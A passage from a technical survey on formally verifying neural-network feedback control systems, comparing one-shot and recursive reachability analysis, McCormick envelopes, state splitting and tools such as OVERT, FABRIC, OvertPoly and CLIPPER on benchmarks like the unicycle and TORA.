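One-shot forward propagation instead gives $p$ and $q$ the same pair of bounds in terms of $x_0$, but loses the fact that $p$ and $q$ are equal. It combines the largest $p$ with the smallest $q$ and gets a range of $[-1,2]$ for $2p - q$. The neuron appears unstable, and the final range is $[0,2]$, twice as wide as the recursive one. Backward propagation avoids this error because it simplifies $2p - q$ to $x_1$ before substituting any bounds.

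### The cart-pole tests

Chen and colleagues then tested separable verifiers on a cart that balances a pole. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons to imitate the whole closed loop in time steps of 0.05 seconds. The initial box was 0.2 wide in the cart's position and velocity and in the pole's angular speed, and 0.07 radians wide in the pole's angle.

With a linear program that used the triangle relaxation, recursive analysis became far too loose within 8 steps, while one-shot analysis still gave informative bounds after 30. The first 8 steps took 161.3 seconds of solver time in one shot and 3.1 seconds recursively, which is 52 times as long. The average one-shot problem over those steps covered only 4.5 times as many control steps as a recursive one, so solving time grew much faster than problem size.

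The second test modelled the controller and the plant separately. The controller was a ReLU network, and the plant was a linear model plus a small tanh network and a disturbance. Chen and colleagues used backward linear bound propagation instead of the linear program. Analysing three steps took 2.22 seconds in one shot and 1.01 seconds recursively. The one-shot boxes were tighter, but both analyses became too conservative after the third step. One-shot analysis removes the error from intermediate boxes, but the relaxation errors alone were large enough to make the bounds too loose.

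Neither model multiplies state variables explicitly, so these tests do not measure the benefit for products in the plant.

### Does the guarantee cover McCormick envelopes?

The theorem assumes that both analyses use identical constraints. A McCormick envelope is separable because it has no auxiliary variables, but its coefficients are the bounds on the two factors being multiplied. The two analyses may produce different bounds, in which case their constraints differ and the theorem does not apply.

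If the verifier runs the recursive analysis first and reuses its ranges in the one-shot problem, the constraints are identical and the guarantee holds. The two-step example did this by using the recursive box $[0,1]^2$ for its envelope.

A one-shot analysis can also compute its own ranges, one operation at a time from the initial set, as Chen and colleagues do for ReLU inputs in the cart-pole test. The constraints then differ from the recursive ones, so the proof does not apply as written, but it extends by induction. If every range so far lies inside its recursive counterpart, the next one does too, because the four McCormick inequalities describe the convex hull of the product's graph, and the hull over a smaller box lies inside the hull over a larger one. The same argument covers the triangle relaxation, which is also a convex hull.

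The argument can fail for a verifier that keeps only one plane and chooses it based on the range. For the lower bound $y \ge \alpha z$ on an unstable ReLU, a common rule sets $\alpha = 1$ if the upper limit of $z$ is larger in magnitude than the lower limit, and $\alpha = 0$ otherwise. A recursive range of $[-1, 0.9]$ gives $\alpha = 0$ and a lower bound of 0 on the neuron's output. A narrower one-shot range of $[-0.8, 0.9]$ gives $\alpha = 1$ and a looser lower bound of −0.8.

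It also fails if the one-shot ranges are wider than the recursive ones. Suppose the verifier in the two-step example skips the recursive pass and assumes only that $x(1)$ and $g(1)$ lie in $[-1,2]$. The upper planes for the second product become $2g(1) - x(1) + 2$ and $2x(1) - g(1) + 2$. Both equal 2.5 at $x(0) = 0.5$, and the lower planes fall to −2. The one-shot result is $[-2, 2.5]$, much wider than the recursive $[0,1]$.

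Both results are sound in every one of these cases, so a verifier that has computed both can keep their intersection.

### What limits the number of steps

A one-shot problem for step $t$ contains $t$ copies of the network and the plant. In a mixed-integer program, each unstable neuron adds one on/off variable per copy. With the five unstable neurons counted earlier for the unicycle controller, 50 steps would need 250 such variables for the network alone. With the 126 counted for TORA, 20 steps would need 2,520. In the worst case, each variable doubles the number of combinations the solver has to consider.

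The variable ranges used to build the McCormick envelopes also limit how tight the one-shot problem can be. If a recursive pass supplies these ranges, the wrapping effect widens them and so loosens the envelopes, even though the one-shot problem discards the boxes themselves. For example, if the widths grow by 10% per step, then after 20 steps they are 6.7 times as large as at the start, and the McCormick gap, which is quadratic in the width, is 45 times as large.

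Long horizons are feasible when the network is small. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) bounded 100 steps in one shot for a quadcopter model with 12 state variables. The calculation took 2,153 seconds, with the initial set split into four parts. The controller had only two hidden layers of 8 neurons and followed a path fixed in advance. When they analysed a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, the computed sets grew out of bounds, although the simulated trajectories did not.

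### OVERT's mixture of short and long steps

Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, limit both problems by restarting the one-shot analysis every few steps. (They call recursive analysis "concrete" and one-shot analysis "symbolic".) Their tool encodes the ReLU network exactly and replaces nonlinear functions in the plant with piecewise linear bounds. For a block of ten steps it works as follows:

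1. It bounds the plant's functions over the current box, computes the next box from them, and saves the bounds. It does this nine times.
2. It bounds the functions over the ninth box for the last step.
3. It joins all ten sets of bounds and ten copies of the network into one mixed-integer program, and minimises and maximises each state variable at step 10.
4. It starts the next block from the resulting box.

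The short steps only supply ranges. In the first block, both analyses use the same bounds on the plant, so by the theorem the one-shot box at step 10 lies inside the recursive one. The restart also prevents the ranges from growing over the whole horizon, because each block begins from the tighter box.

The gain was clearest on an inverted pendulum. The task was to prove that its angle stays above −0.2167 radians for 25 steps, starting between 1 and 1.2 radians. The mixture with one-shot sets at steps 10, 20 and 25 proved this for both controllers tested, while purely recursive analysis proved it for neither. For the larger controller, with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, the mixture took just under 12 minutes and recursive analysis took under 4. On the smaller controller, NNV, the set-propagation toolbox from the rover comparison, ran for 483 seconds without proving the property, while OVERT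 took 99 seconds. Sidrane and colleagues had to add support for discrete-time systems to NNV, so this comparison does not test NNV at its best.

On the other benchmarks the mixture improved less on recursive analysis:

| Benchmark | Steps | One-shot sets at steps | Gain over recursive analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 25 | 10, 20, 25 | Decides whether the proof succeeds |
| TORA | 15 | 5, 10, 15 | Smaller |
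| Car (the unicycle model) | 10 | 5, 10 | Smaller |
| Adaptive cruise control | 55 | 20, 40, 55 | Modest |

Sidrane and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on TORA and the car partly to the earlier restarts, which they needed to keep the programs solvable. For cruise control, they cite the behavior of the loop itself. The pendulum's dynamics contain a sine but no product of variables. Of these four benchmarks, only the car multiplies two different state variables. OVERT is therefore good evidence that longer blocks reduce wrapping, but weaker evidence about how well they work when the dynamics multiply variables.

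Instead of computing the reachable set, OVERT can also use the solver to check whether any trajectory that satisfies the bounds ends in the unsafe set. If none does, the property holds. This feasibility query doesn't require the minimum and maximum of each state variable, and it avoids the error added by enclosing the final set in a box. In the experiments it covered the whole horizon without a restart, although one-step passes still supplied the ranges. For the largest TORA controller, with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the time fell from more than 18 hours to less than 9 minutes. On the other benchmarks, the two approaches' times were usually of the same order of magnitude.

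### Working from both ends with FABRIC

A verifier can also shorten the forward analysis by working backwards from the goal or the unsafe set. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* splits a horizon of $T$ steps into $F$ forward steps from the initial set and $B$ backward steps from the target.

To prove the avoid property, FABRIC over-approximates the set of states from which at least one disturbance sequence leads into the unsafe set within $B$ steps. The forward set at step $F$ must not intersect this over-approximation, and no forward set up to that step may intersect the unsafe set. To prove the reach property, FABRIC under-approximates the set of states from which every disturbance sequence leads into the goal in $B$ steps. The forward set at step $F$ must lie inside this under-approximation.

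Backward analysis makes the problem of ranges harder. The verifier searches for earlier states whose relaxed successors lie in the target, but it needs a range for those states before it can build the relaxation. FABRIC starts with the whole operating domain, a large box chosen in advance. It solves for the smallest and largest value of each state variable, uses the resulting box as the new range, and repeats until the volume stops shrinking appreciably or ten rounds have passed. In a test over five backward steps, repeating this reduced the computed volume by a factor of about 3.5 for the unicycle. For Attitude, an aircraft model whose equations are almost entirely products, the factor was about 200, at 4 to 15 times the computing time.

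The under-approximation needs a different method because a relaxation can only add states. FABRIC's most successful variant samples states from the over-approximated set and keeps those that provably reach the goal. It fits a box inside their convex hull, then runs a sound forward analysis to certify the whole box. Five steps back from the unicycle's goal, the certified boxes had less than 4% of the goal's volume. Each backward step can therefore replace a forward step but leave a smaller target.

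The next table compares computing times for the largest of the three controllers tested on each benchmark. In this version of the unicycle benchmark, the goal is near the point (2, 2) and a box around the origin is unsafe.

| Benchmark | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis only (s) | FABRIC, reach (s) | FABRIC, avoid (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 15 + 5 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Unicycle | 47 + 3 | 2,928 | 385 | 409 |
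| Attitude | 8 + 2 | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 |

One forward-only run checks both properties, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each. When its two times are added together, FABRIC is 3.7 times as fast as the forward-only run on the unicycle, about half as fast on Attitude, and nearly eight times slower on TORA. An implementation of FABRIC that reused the forward sets for both properties would be somewhat faster. The tests measure speed, so they don't show whether backward analysis can prove properties that forward analysis cannot.

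The unicycle result is surprising because FABRIC replaces only three of its 50 forward steps. It also restarts the one-shot analysis within the other 47, splitting them into four blocks of ten steps and one of seven. A likely reason for the speedup is the shorter last block, since mixed-integer programs can become much harder with each added step.

The avoid proof also requires the loop to stay inside the operating domain during the last $B$ steps, because the backward sets contain no states outside it. The domain listed for the unicycle limits its speed to between −1 and 1, but the car starts at 1.5. The proof is therefore valid only if the car has slowed to 1 or less by step 47.

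## How much do splitting and piecewise bounds recover?

Longer blocks and backward steps reduce wrapping, but the relaxation gap of every product still depends on the width of its factors' ranges. A verifier can narrow those ranges by splitting the set of states into smaller boxes and bounding each box separately. If the property holds on every box, it holds on the whole set. With enough boxes, the relaxation gaps become as small as the proof requires, so the practical limit is the number of boxes.

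### What narrower boxes cost

Because the McCormick envelope's largest gap is $\Delta x\,\Delta y/4$, cutting $x$ into $N$ slices and $y$ into $M$ gives $NM$ boxes, each with a largest gap of

$$\frac{\Delta x\,\Delta y}{4NM}.$$

For a single product, then, a hundred boxes reduce the gap a hundredfold, however the verifier shares the cuts between the two factors.

Splitting takes much more computation when every state variable needs slices. Cutting each of $n$ variables into $N$ slices produces $N^n$ boxes, but the gap still falls only by a factor of $N^2$. Reducing the gap from $g_0$ to $g$ therefore takes about $(g_0/g)^{n/2}$ boxes. The table starts from factors with ranges of width 1, where the gap is 0.25.

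| Target gap | Slices per variable | Boxes for $n=2$ | Boxes for $n=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 2 | 4 | 4,096 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 25 | 244 million |
| 0.0025 | 10 | 100 | $10^{12}$ |

At one millisecond per box, the last row takes a tenth of a second with two variables and about 32 years with twelve.

The last column is a worst case, because a plant with twelve variables and only one product needs only 100 boxes to tighten it. The starting set may also be narrow in some directions. *Closing the Loop*, by Akinwande and colleagues, describes a quadrotor benchmark in which six of the twelve state variables start in intervals 0.8 wide and the other six start at exactly zero. Cutting each of those six intervals into ten slices gives a million boxes. A few steps later, though, all twelve variables may be uncertain.

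It also matters which variable the verifier cuts. In the wide unicycle region from earlier, speeds are in $[1,2]$ and headings are in $[1.6, 2.6]$. Cutting the speed into ten slices reduces the largest gap for speed times cosine from 0.207 to 0.021, but the straight line above the cosine is still up to 0.063 too high. Cutting the heading into ten slices reduces the product gap to about 0.025 and the cosine's error to about 0.001. Cutting the heading is clearly better for the same number of boxes, because it also tightens the bound on the cosine.

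Other errors shrink more slowly than the product gap. The triangle gap of an unstable ReLU falls only in proportion to the width of its input range, unless a cut puts the kink on the boundary between two boxes. Wrapping also shrinks only in proportion to the width. In the earlier example of a square that rotates by 45 degrees per step, a single computed box was 16 times too wide after eight steps. Suppose the verifier cuts the square $[-1,1]^2$ into $N$ slices each way and follows every small square separately. Each small box still grows 16-fold, but its centre moves exactly, so the outermost box reaches to

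$$1 + \frac{15}{N}$$

instead of 1. With $N = 10$, a hundred boxes bring this distance down from 16 to 2.5. Getting within 10% of the true value takes 22,500 boxes.

These figures hold only if the verifier keeps the pieces separate for all eight steps. If it merges them into one box after every step, splitting removes none of the wrapping, because the smallest box around the rotated square is the same whether or not the square was split. Splitting still narrows the ranges for the products within each step, and merging stops the number of boxes from multiplying.

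Everett, Habibi and colleagues made a strong practical case for splitting in their 2021 work on neural feedback loops. Their linear relaxation was looser than an earlier method based on semidefinite programming, a more computationally demanding form of convex optimisation. But it was much faster, and they used some of the time saved to partition the initial set. They reported a fivefold reduction in conservatism in 150 times less computing time than the state of the art.

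### Piecewise McCormick envelopes

A verifier can leave the choice of piece to a mixed-integer solver instead of analysing every box in turn. Divide the range of $x$ at points $x_L = a_0 < a_1 < \dots < a_N = x_U$, and let the binary variable $z_k$ be 1 when $x$ lies in the $k$-th interval. Give each interval its own copies $x_k$ and $y_k$ of the two factors:

$$
\begin{aligned}
&\sum_k z_k = 1, \qquad x = \sum_k x_k, \qquad y = \sum_k y_k,\\
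&a_{k-1} z_k \le x_k \le a_k z_k, \qquad y_L z_k \le y_k \le y_U z_k.
\end{aligned}
$$

The copies in every unselected interval are zero. The first McCormick inequality then becomes

$$w \ge \sum_k \big(a_{k-1}\, y_k + y_L\, x_k - a_{k-1}\, y_L\, z_k\big),$$

and the other three change in the same way. Only the selected interval contributes to the sum, so the solver gets the envelope for a box of width $a_k - a_{k-1}$.

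When the $z_k$ can take fractional values, as at the start of the solver's search, these constraints give the ordinary envelope over the whole box. They cannot be tighter, because that envelope is already the convex hull. All of the improvement comes from branching on the binary variables. A one-shot problem with $N$ pieces per step has $N^T$ combinations of pieces over $T$ steps, and in the worst case the solver tries all of them. Usually it can discard many combinations together, which explicit splitting into a fixed grid of boxes cannot do.

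Products with a common factor can share pieces. In the unicycle, $v\cos\theta$ and $v\sin\theta$ use the same ten slices of speed, so a ten-step block needs 100 binary variables for the two products together.

### Tightening ranges before solving

An envelope uses the ranges of both factors, and cutting one factor often restricts the other. The earlier example $x(1-x)$ on $[0,1]$ shows how much this can matter. With $y = 1-x$, the ordinary envelope gives an upper bound of 0.5, against a true maximum of 0.25. Cutting $x$ at 0.5 while leaving $y$ in $[0,1]$ gives 1/3. But when $x$ is at most 0.5, $y$ must be at least 0.5. With that narrower range, the upper bound on this piece becomes

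$$w \le 0.5\,y + 0.5\,x - 0.25 = 0.25,$$

which is exact. The other piece gives the same value by symmetry.

More pieces do not always help. Three equal slices of $x$, with tightened ranges for $y$, give a bound of 0.278 because the middle box is centred on $x = y = 0.5$, where the envelope is loosest and the product is largest. Adding cuts to an existing division never loosens the envelope, but switching to a different division with more pieces can.

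A general way to tighten ranges is to minimise and maximise each variable over the current relaxation, rebuild the envelopes from the new ranges, and repeat. Each round requires solving two optimisation problems per variable. FABRIC applies this principle when it repeatedly reduces ranges in its backward analysis.

When a mixed-integer program represents a ReLU network exactly, tighter ranges can settle whether a neuron is on or off, which shortens the search but does not change the answer. *Polyhedral Enclosures* compares the default range calculation in its tool, OvertPoly, with linear bound propagation. On TORA, the number of unstable neurons fell from 126 to 53 and the running time fell by 13%, while the volume of the final set stayed the same. On the unicycle, both calculations left five unstable neurons. For products, by contrast, narrower ranges improve the final bounds, unless the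 solver splits the ranges so finely that the envelopes are almost exact.

Extra constraints on the network had mixed effects. When the same team added the first 100 inequalities from a family that relaxes a ReLU together with its weighted inputs, TORA's time fell from 520 to 305 seconds, but the unicycle's rose from 1,949 to 2,285 seconds.

### OVERT: products as one-variable functions

OVERT avoids multivariate envelopes altogether. Sidrane and colleagues rewrite the plant's equations as a list of simple constraints, each containing a sum, a difference or a function of one variable. They convert products with the identity

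$$xy = \exp(\log x + \log y), \qquad x, y > 0,$$

and quotients in the same way, with a minus sign. Because state variables can be zero or negative, they first transform each factor so that the logarithm's argument lies in $[\xi, 1+\xi]$, where $\xi$ is a small positive constant.

One way to write this transformation is $x = \alpha + \Delta x\, s$ and $y = \beta + \Delta y\, t$, with $\alpha = x_L - \xi\,\Delta x$ and $\beta = y_L - \xi\,\Delta y$. Then

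$$xy = \alpha\beta + \beta\,\Delta x\, s + \alpha\,\Delta y\, t + \Delta x\,\Delta y\,\exp(\log s + \log t).$$

The first three terms are constant or linear. The last one needs bounds on two logarithms and an exponential.

For each one-variable function, OVERT finds the intervals on which it curves only one way and bounds it there with chords on one side and tangents on the other. It places the breakpoints to minimise the area between bound and function. If $p < q < r$ are three neighbouring breakpoints of the chords, the best position for $q$ satisfies

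$$(r - p)\, f'(q) = f(r) - f(p),$$

so the function's slope at $q$ equals the slope of the line joining its values at $p$ and $r$. For $f(x) = x^2$ this gives equal spacing. A numerical solver finds the points, and an error in their position makes the bound looser but not invalid, because any chord of a convex function lies above it. OVERT also shifts every bound outwards by a small amount to guard against rounding errors.

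With a single chord below each logarithm, the rewriting has no advantage over the McCormick envelope. At the centre of the box, $s = t = 1/2 + \xi$, the two chords give a lower bound of $\xi(1+\xi)$ for $st$ even if the exponential is exact. The error is

$$\left(\tfrac12 + \xi\right)^2 - \xi(1+\xi) = \tfrac14$$

for every $\xi$, which is exactly the McCormick gap, and the bounds on the exponential add to it. More segments help quickly. With $\xi = 0.1$ and two chords below each logarithm, placed by OVERT's rule, the error at the centre falls to about 0.07, again with an exact exponential.

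Every extra segment enlarges the mixed-integer program. In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the largest relative error of each one-variable bound below 2%. They found that solving time depended much more on the network's binary variables than on the plant's. In preliminary trials, splitting the initial set gave tighter reachable sets, but they did not study its effect on running time.

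### OvertPoly: bounds on a grid

OvertPoly keeps the products but bounds them on a grid. To enclose $v\cos\theta$, it computes OVERT's bounds for the cosine and uses their breakpoints as grid coordinates for $\theta$. It then combines the bounds on the two factors into a lower and an upper value at every point of a grid over $v$ and $\theta$. Between grid points, it interpolates these values linearly over triangles.

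Sums are easy because the tool can add the values at each point. For products, the basic method takes the smallest and largest values of both factors on every grid cell and multiplies them by interval arithmetic. Each grid point lies on the corner of several cells, so the tool assigns it the loosest of their bounds. The resulting bounds are sound but quite loose. For $st$ on the unit square with cells 0.1 wide, the true value at the centre is 0.25, and the grid allows anything from 0.16 to 0.36. A single McCormick envelope over the whole square allows 0 to 0.5 there, so using 100 cells narrows the range only by a factor of 2.5. A separate envelope on each cell would be off by at most 0.0025.

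Akinwande and colleagues therefore added McCormick envelopes as an option for products. On the unicycle, the set computed after five steps was 56% smaller in volume than with interval products, and the computation time rose from 19.8 to 23.8 seconds. If all four of the set's widths shrank by the same proportion, each became about 19% narrower. Akinwande and colleagues expect the benefit to grow with the horizon as errors accumulate, but the test stopped at five steps.

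To encode the enclosure for a solver, OvertPoly writes the state as a weighted average of grid points $p_j$ with lower and upper values $L(p_j)$ and $U(p_j)$:

$$x = \sum_j \lambda_j\, p_j, \qquad \sum_j \lambda_j\, L(p_j) \le y \le \sum_j \lambda_j\, U(p_j), \qquad \lambda_j \ge 0,\ \ \sum_j \lambda_j = 1.$$

Here $y$ is the value of the nonlinear function. Binary variables select one triangle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and only the corners of that triangle may have nonzero weight. A ten-by-ten grid has 200 triangles, so this form needs 200 binary variables. A more compact encoding numbers the triangles in binary and needs only eight.

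The compact encoding reduced the time from 520 to 354 seconds on TORA and from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds on the unicycle. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the number of binary variables is not the main influence on solving time.

Grids would run into the $N^n$ problem if each one covered the whole state. OvertPoly can limit this because most terms contain few variables. It also omits from each optimisation problem the parts of the model that do not affect the variable being bounded. On the adaptive cruise control benchmark, which has six state variables but only two or three in each update, this reduced the time from 186 to 12 seconds.

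### CLIPPER: splitting the state at any step

Mixed-integer programs become slow to solve for large networks. CLIPPER, the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, keeps OvertPoly's grid enclosures but replaces the mixed-integer solver with linear bound propagation and branch and bound.

Linear bound propagation accepts only one lower and one upper plane per function, so CLIPPER first has to relax each grid enclosure. For any slope $a$, it uses the lower plane

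$$a\cdot x + b, \qquad b = \min_j \big(L(p_j) - a\cdot p_j\big).$$

The offset $b$ is the largest that keeps the lower plane on or below the lower value at every grid point. Checking the grid points is enough because the enclosure is linear between them. The upper plane's offset is the smallest that keeps it on or above the upper value at every grid point. Any slope gives a valid bound with these offsets, so CLIPPER can adjust the slopes by gradient descent, as other verifiers do for unstable ReLUs.

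A single plane can lose most of the grid's detail. Suppose a grid on $[-1,1]$ has points at −1, 0 and 1, with upper values 1, 0 and 1 for the function $x^2$. The grid's upper bound is $|x|$, but any single line above it has a height of at least 1 at $x = 0$. After a cut at 0, each half has a line that matches $|x|$ exactly. CLIPPER recovers tightness by cutting an enclosure along a grid line and giving each part its own planes. If the planes keep the same slopes, the two parts are never looser than the original.

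CLIPPER puts these planes and the controller's neurons in one computation that covers the whole horizon. GenBaB splits neurons in such a computation, and CLIPPER can also split the state at any step. Splitting state variable $k$ at step $t$ creates one subproblem for trajectories with $x_k(t) \le \gamma$ and another for those with $x_k(t) \ge \gamma$. At $t = 0$, this is ordinary splitting of the initial set. At a later step, CLIPPER restarts the recursive analysis from each piece to get narrower ranges for the rest of the horizon, then uses those ranges to compute one-shot bounds. If $\gamma$ is not on an enclosure's grid line, CLIPPER extends that enclosure to the nearest grid line, so neighbouring pieces may overlap slightly.

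Splitting the box at a later step can remove width that splitting the initial set cannot. In the earlier one-variable model with a disturbance of 0.006 per step, the computed box grew to a width of almost 0.1 after 50 steps even when it started as a single point, so no split of the initial set can bring the width below that value. A split at step 40 also divides the width that came from disturbances and loose bounds. Some of the pieces may contain no reachable states, but the verifier still has to prove the property on them.

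To choose the next split, CLIPPER propagates backwards from the bound being improved and computes the bound's gradient with respect to every state variable and neuron input. It picks the one with the largest gradient and splits its range at the midpoint, moving the cut to a grid line where necessary. The rule compares state and neuron splits by the same measure and takes little computation. But a gradient measures the bound's sensitivity to small changes, so it may not predict the effect of halving a range. Akinwande and colleagues did not compare the rule with alternatives and left better rules to future work.

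The rule never selected a neuron to split on the competition benchmarks. The controllers are small, and most of the error that affects the bounds comes from the plant. In the unicycle's first recursive pass, only seven of the 500 neurons were unstable. These experiments therefore support CLIPPER's state splitting but don't test how well it combines state and neuron splits.

### Joint bounds against term-by-term bounds

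CLIPPER bounds $v\cos\theta$ jointly, with planes in $v$ and $\theta$. The alternative is to bound the cosine and the product separately and substitute one bound into the other. Akinwande and colleagues compared these options on the unicycle at step 15, adjusting the slopes for 50 gradient steps in each version, without splitting.

| How the planes were built | Volume of the computed set | Time (s) |
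|---|---|---|
| Jointly, from the grid | $4.07\times10^{-6}$ | 12.4 |
| Term by term, with OVERT's one-variable bounds | $1.23\times10^{-6}$ | 88.3 |
| Term by term, with standard linear propagation | $1.21\times10^{-6}$ | 88.0 |

Bounding each term separately made the set about 3.3 times smaller but took seven times as long. If all four widths shrank equally, each became about 26% narrower. The two term-by-term versions gave almost identical results, so the choice of one-variable bounds made little difference here.

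Over the same box, the best joint plane is never looser than a term-by-term one. Substituting a line for the cosine into a plane for the product gives a plane in $v$ and $\theta$ below $v\cos\theta$, and a joint method can keep the same slopes and raise that plane until it touches the surface. CLIPPER raises its plane only until it touches the grid's lower values, which already lie below the true function. Its extra looseness most likely comes from those values, or from a search over slopes that stopped too early. The experiment is therefore evidence only against CLIPPER's way of building joint bounds.

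OvertPoly and OVERT show a similar trade-off inside mixed-integer programs. Akinwande and colleagues trained new unicycle controllers with 250, 500 and 1,000 neurons and ran both tools on them. OvertPoly, which combines the terms on a grid, was four to seven times as fast, but its sets were 1.3 to 2.3 times as large. They also ran a one-shot analysis of 20 steps on a modified version of the product-heavy Attitude benchmark. OVERT's sets were several orders of magnitude smaller, but it exceeded a three-hour limit by the third step, while OvertPoly stayed within the limit for all 20.

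The faster bounds may be the better choice, depending on how the verifier uses the time saved. In the 88 seconds that the term-by-term version took, CLIPPER could have bounded about seven boxes jointly. Seven well-chosen boxes might make up for a factor of 3.3 in volume, but the comparison did not test this because it gave every version the same number of gradient steps rather than the same time.

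### Splitting later states against splitting inputs

*Closing the Loop* also measured the value of splitting intermediate states. One version could split only the initial set, while the other could split the state at any step. Both stopped after creating 96 subproblems.

| Benchmark | Splits allowed | Volume of the final set | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Initial set only | $7.39\times10^{-6}$ | 86.1 |
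| Unicycle | Any step | $5.40\times10^{-6}$ | 107.9 |
| Attitude | Initial set only | $4.53\times10^{-7}$ | 2,272 |
| Attitude | Any step | $2.71\times10^{-7}$ | 2,619 |

Splitting at any step made the final sets 1.4 times smaller by volume for the unicycle and 1.7 times smaller for Attitude, and took 25% and 15% longer. Spread evenly over the unicycle's four variables or Attitude's six, the reduction is about 8% in width per variable. That could be enough for a proof that misses its goal box by a few percent, but one that misses by a factor of two would need far more subproblems. Divided evenly, 96 boxes give about three slices per variable in four dimensions and two in six.

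The tightest set is also not always necessary. In its main run, CLIPPER proved Attitude's safety property in 3.5 seconds, a small fraction of the time either version took in this test. The unicycle took 79 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty there to wrapping. CLIPPER encloses every reachable set in a box, but the unicycle's set rotates as the car turns, so the verifier needs more splits to compensate.

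## Do richer sets or semidefinite relaxations handle products better?

A verifier can describe each reachable set by a formula that keeps some relations between the state variables, or relax several products together in a semidefinite program, instead of splitting boxes. Either approach can bound a product more tightly than the McCormick envelope when the two factors depend on each other. This advantage is hard to keep over many steps because the formulas and matrices grow quickly.

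### One product in several representations

In an earlier example, the plant multiplied its state $x$ by a gain $g$, and the network set the gain to $1-x$. Add a disturbance of up to 0.1 to the gain, and let $x$ range over $[0,1]$:

$$x = 0.5 + 0.5a,\qquad g = 0.5 - 0.5a + 0.1b,\qquad a, b \in [-1,1].$$

The next state is $w = xg$, whose true range is $[-0.1,\ 0.3025]$. Interval arithmetic ignores the link between $x$ and $g$ and returns $[-0.1, 1.1]$. The McCormick envelope, combined with the constraint $0.9 \le x + g \le 1.1$, gives $[-0.1, 0.6]$.

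The formulas for $x$ and $g$ describe a zonotope, which is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, called generators, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1. The shared factor $a$ records that $g$ falls as $x$ rises. Multiplying the two formulas gives

$$w = 0.25 - 0.25a^2 + 0.05b + 0.05ab.$$

A zonotope has no quadratic terms, so the verifier must enclose them. Since $a^2$ lies in $[0,1]$, the verifier can replace it with $0.5 + 0.5c$, where $c$ is a new factor. It can replace $ab$ with another new factor, $d$. The resulting range is $[-0.1, 0.35]$, much tighter than McCormick's because a square cannot be negative. But $c$ is independent of $a$, so the enclosure no longer shows how $w$ depends on $x$.

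If the factors vary independently, the zonotope has no such advantage. The quadratic term is $\tfrac14\Delta x\,\Delta y\,ab$, and the zonotope allows an error of $\Delta x\,\Delta y/4$ in each direction everywhere in the box. The McCormick envelope allows that much error in both directions only at the centre. Each of the zonotope's two bounding planes is the average of the two McCormick planes on the same side.

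A polynomial zonotope also allows powers and products of the factors, so it can represent $w$ exactly. Its general form, which Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, store compactly by listing only the terms that occur, is

$$c + \sum_i \Big(\prod_k \alpha_k^{E_{ki}}\Big)\,G_i + \sum_j \beta_j\,H_j,$$

where $c$ is the centre, $G_i$ and $H_j$ are generators, and $E_{ki}$ are whole-number exponents. Each dependent factor $\alpha_k$ can appear in many terms. Each independent factor $\beta_j$ appears in only one, which makes calculations faster but usually approximate. The formula for $w$ stays exact only if both $a$ and $b$ are dependent factors.

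Even an exact set can give a loose bound. To compare $w$ with a safety limit, the verifier must find the range of a polynomial, and bounding it term by term gives $[-0.1, 0.35]$ again. A better range-finding method can recover the true maximum of 0.3025, but it takes more computation.

A Taylor model consists of a polynomial and an error interval, called the remainder. Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers*, give the standard product rule:

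$$(p_1, I_1)\times(p_2, I_2) = \big(p_1p_2,\ \ \mathrm{Int}(p_1)\,I_2 + \mathrm{Int}(p_2)\,I_1 + I_1I_2\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Int}(p)$ is an interval bound on the polynomial $p$. Suppose the disturbance is in the remainder of $g$. The product then has the polynomial $0.25 - 0.25a^2$ and the remainder $[0,1]\cdot[-0.1,0.1] = [-0.1,0.1]$, which gives a range of $[-0.1, 0.35]$. The upper limit is too high because the polynomial peaks at $x = 0.5$, where the disturbance can change the product by only 0.05.

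### Mixed monotone methods

A system is monotone if raising one state variable never lowers any variable at the next step. Its lowest and highest starting corners then produce trajectories that enclose all the others. Few closed loops are monotone, but a mixed monotone method builds a larger system that is. It finds a function $d(x, \hat x)$ that rises with its first argument, falls with its second, and equals the true dynamics when the two arguments are equal. The limits of the box then evolve as

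$$x_L(t+1) = d\big(x_L(t), x_U(t)\big),\qquad x_U(t+1) = d\big(x_U(t), x_L(t)\big).$$

Disturbances enter the same way, through their lower and upper limits. With $n$ state variables, the larger system has only $2n$, so the method takes little computation. Jafarpour and colleagues used this construction in the car experiment that compared local, hybrid and global bounds.

The tightness of the bounds depends on the choice of $d$. For $w$, bounding each factor separately gives $[-0.1, 1.1]$. Another standard choice, which adds $1.1x$ to the dynamics to make them increasing and then subtracts $1.1\hat x$, gives $[-1.1, 1.2]$. The tightest choice uses the exact minimum and maximum over the box, but finding them for a complicated plant can be as hard as the original problem. Even this choice keeps only a box, so the wrapping effect remains.

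| Method | Computed range of $w$ | Dependence on $x$ that it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−0.1, 1.1] | None |
| McCormick with the constraint on $x+g$ | [−0.1, 0.6] | Linear inequalities |
| Mixed monotone, tightest choice | [−0.1, 0.3025] | None |
| Zonotope | [−0.1, 0.35] | None here, because the linear terms in $a$ cancel |
| Taylor model of degree 2 | [−0.1, 0.35] | The polynomial in $a$ |
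| Polynomial zonotope | [−0.1, 0.35], or [−0.1, 0.3025] with exact range-finding | All of it |

### What grows over a long horizon

If each step multiplies two state variables, the degree of the polynomials can double every time. Formulas that start out linear can reach degree 1,024 after ten steps. Taylor-model tools therefore cap the degree at some $k$ and move all higher-degree terms into the remainder.

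Even a low maximum degree allows many terms when there are many state variables. A polynomial of degree $k$ in $n$ variables has up to $\binom{n+k}{k}$ terms. At degree 4, that is 70 terms for the unicycle's four state variables, 1,820 for 12 and about 1.28 million for 72. The verifier needs one such polynomial for every state variable.

The remainder is an interval, so it does not keep the truncated terms' dependence on the initial state. Le and colleagues warn that once remainders become large, Taylor-model arithmetic turns into interval analysis and error builds up rapidly.

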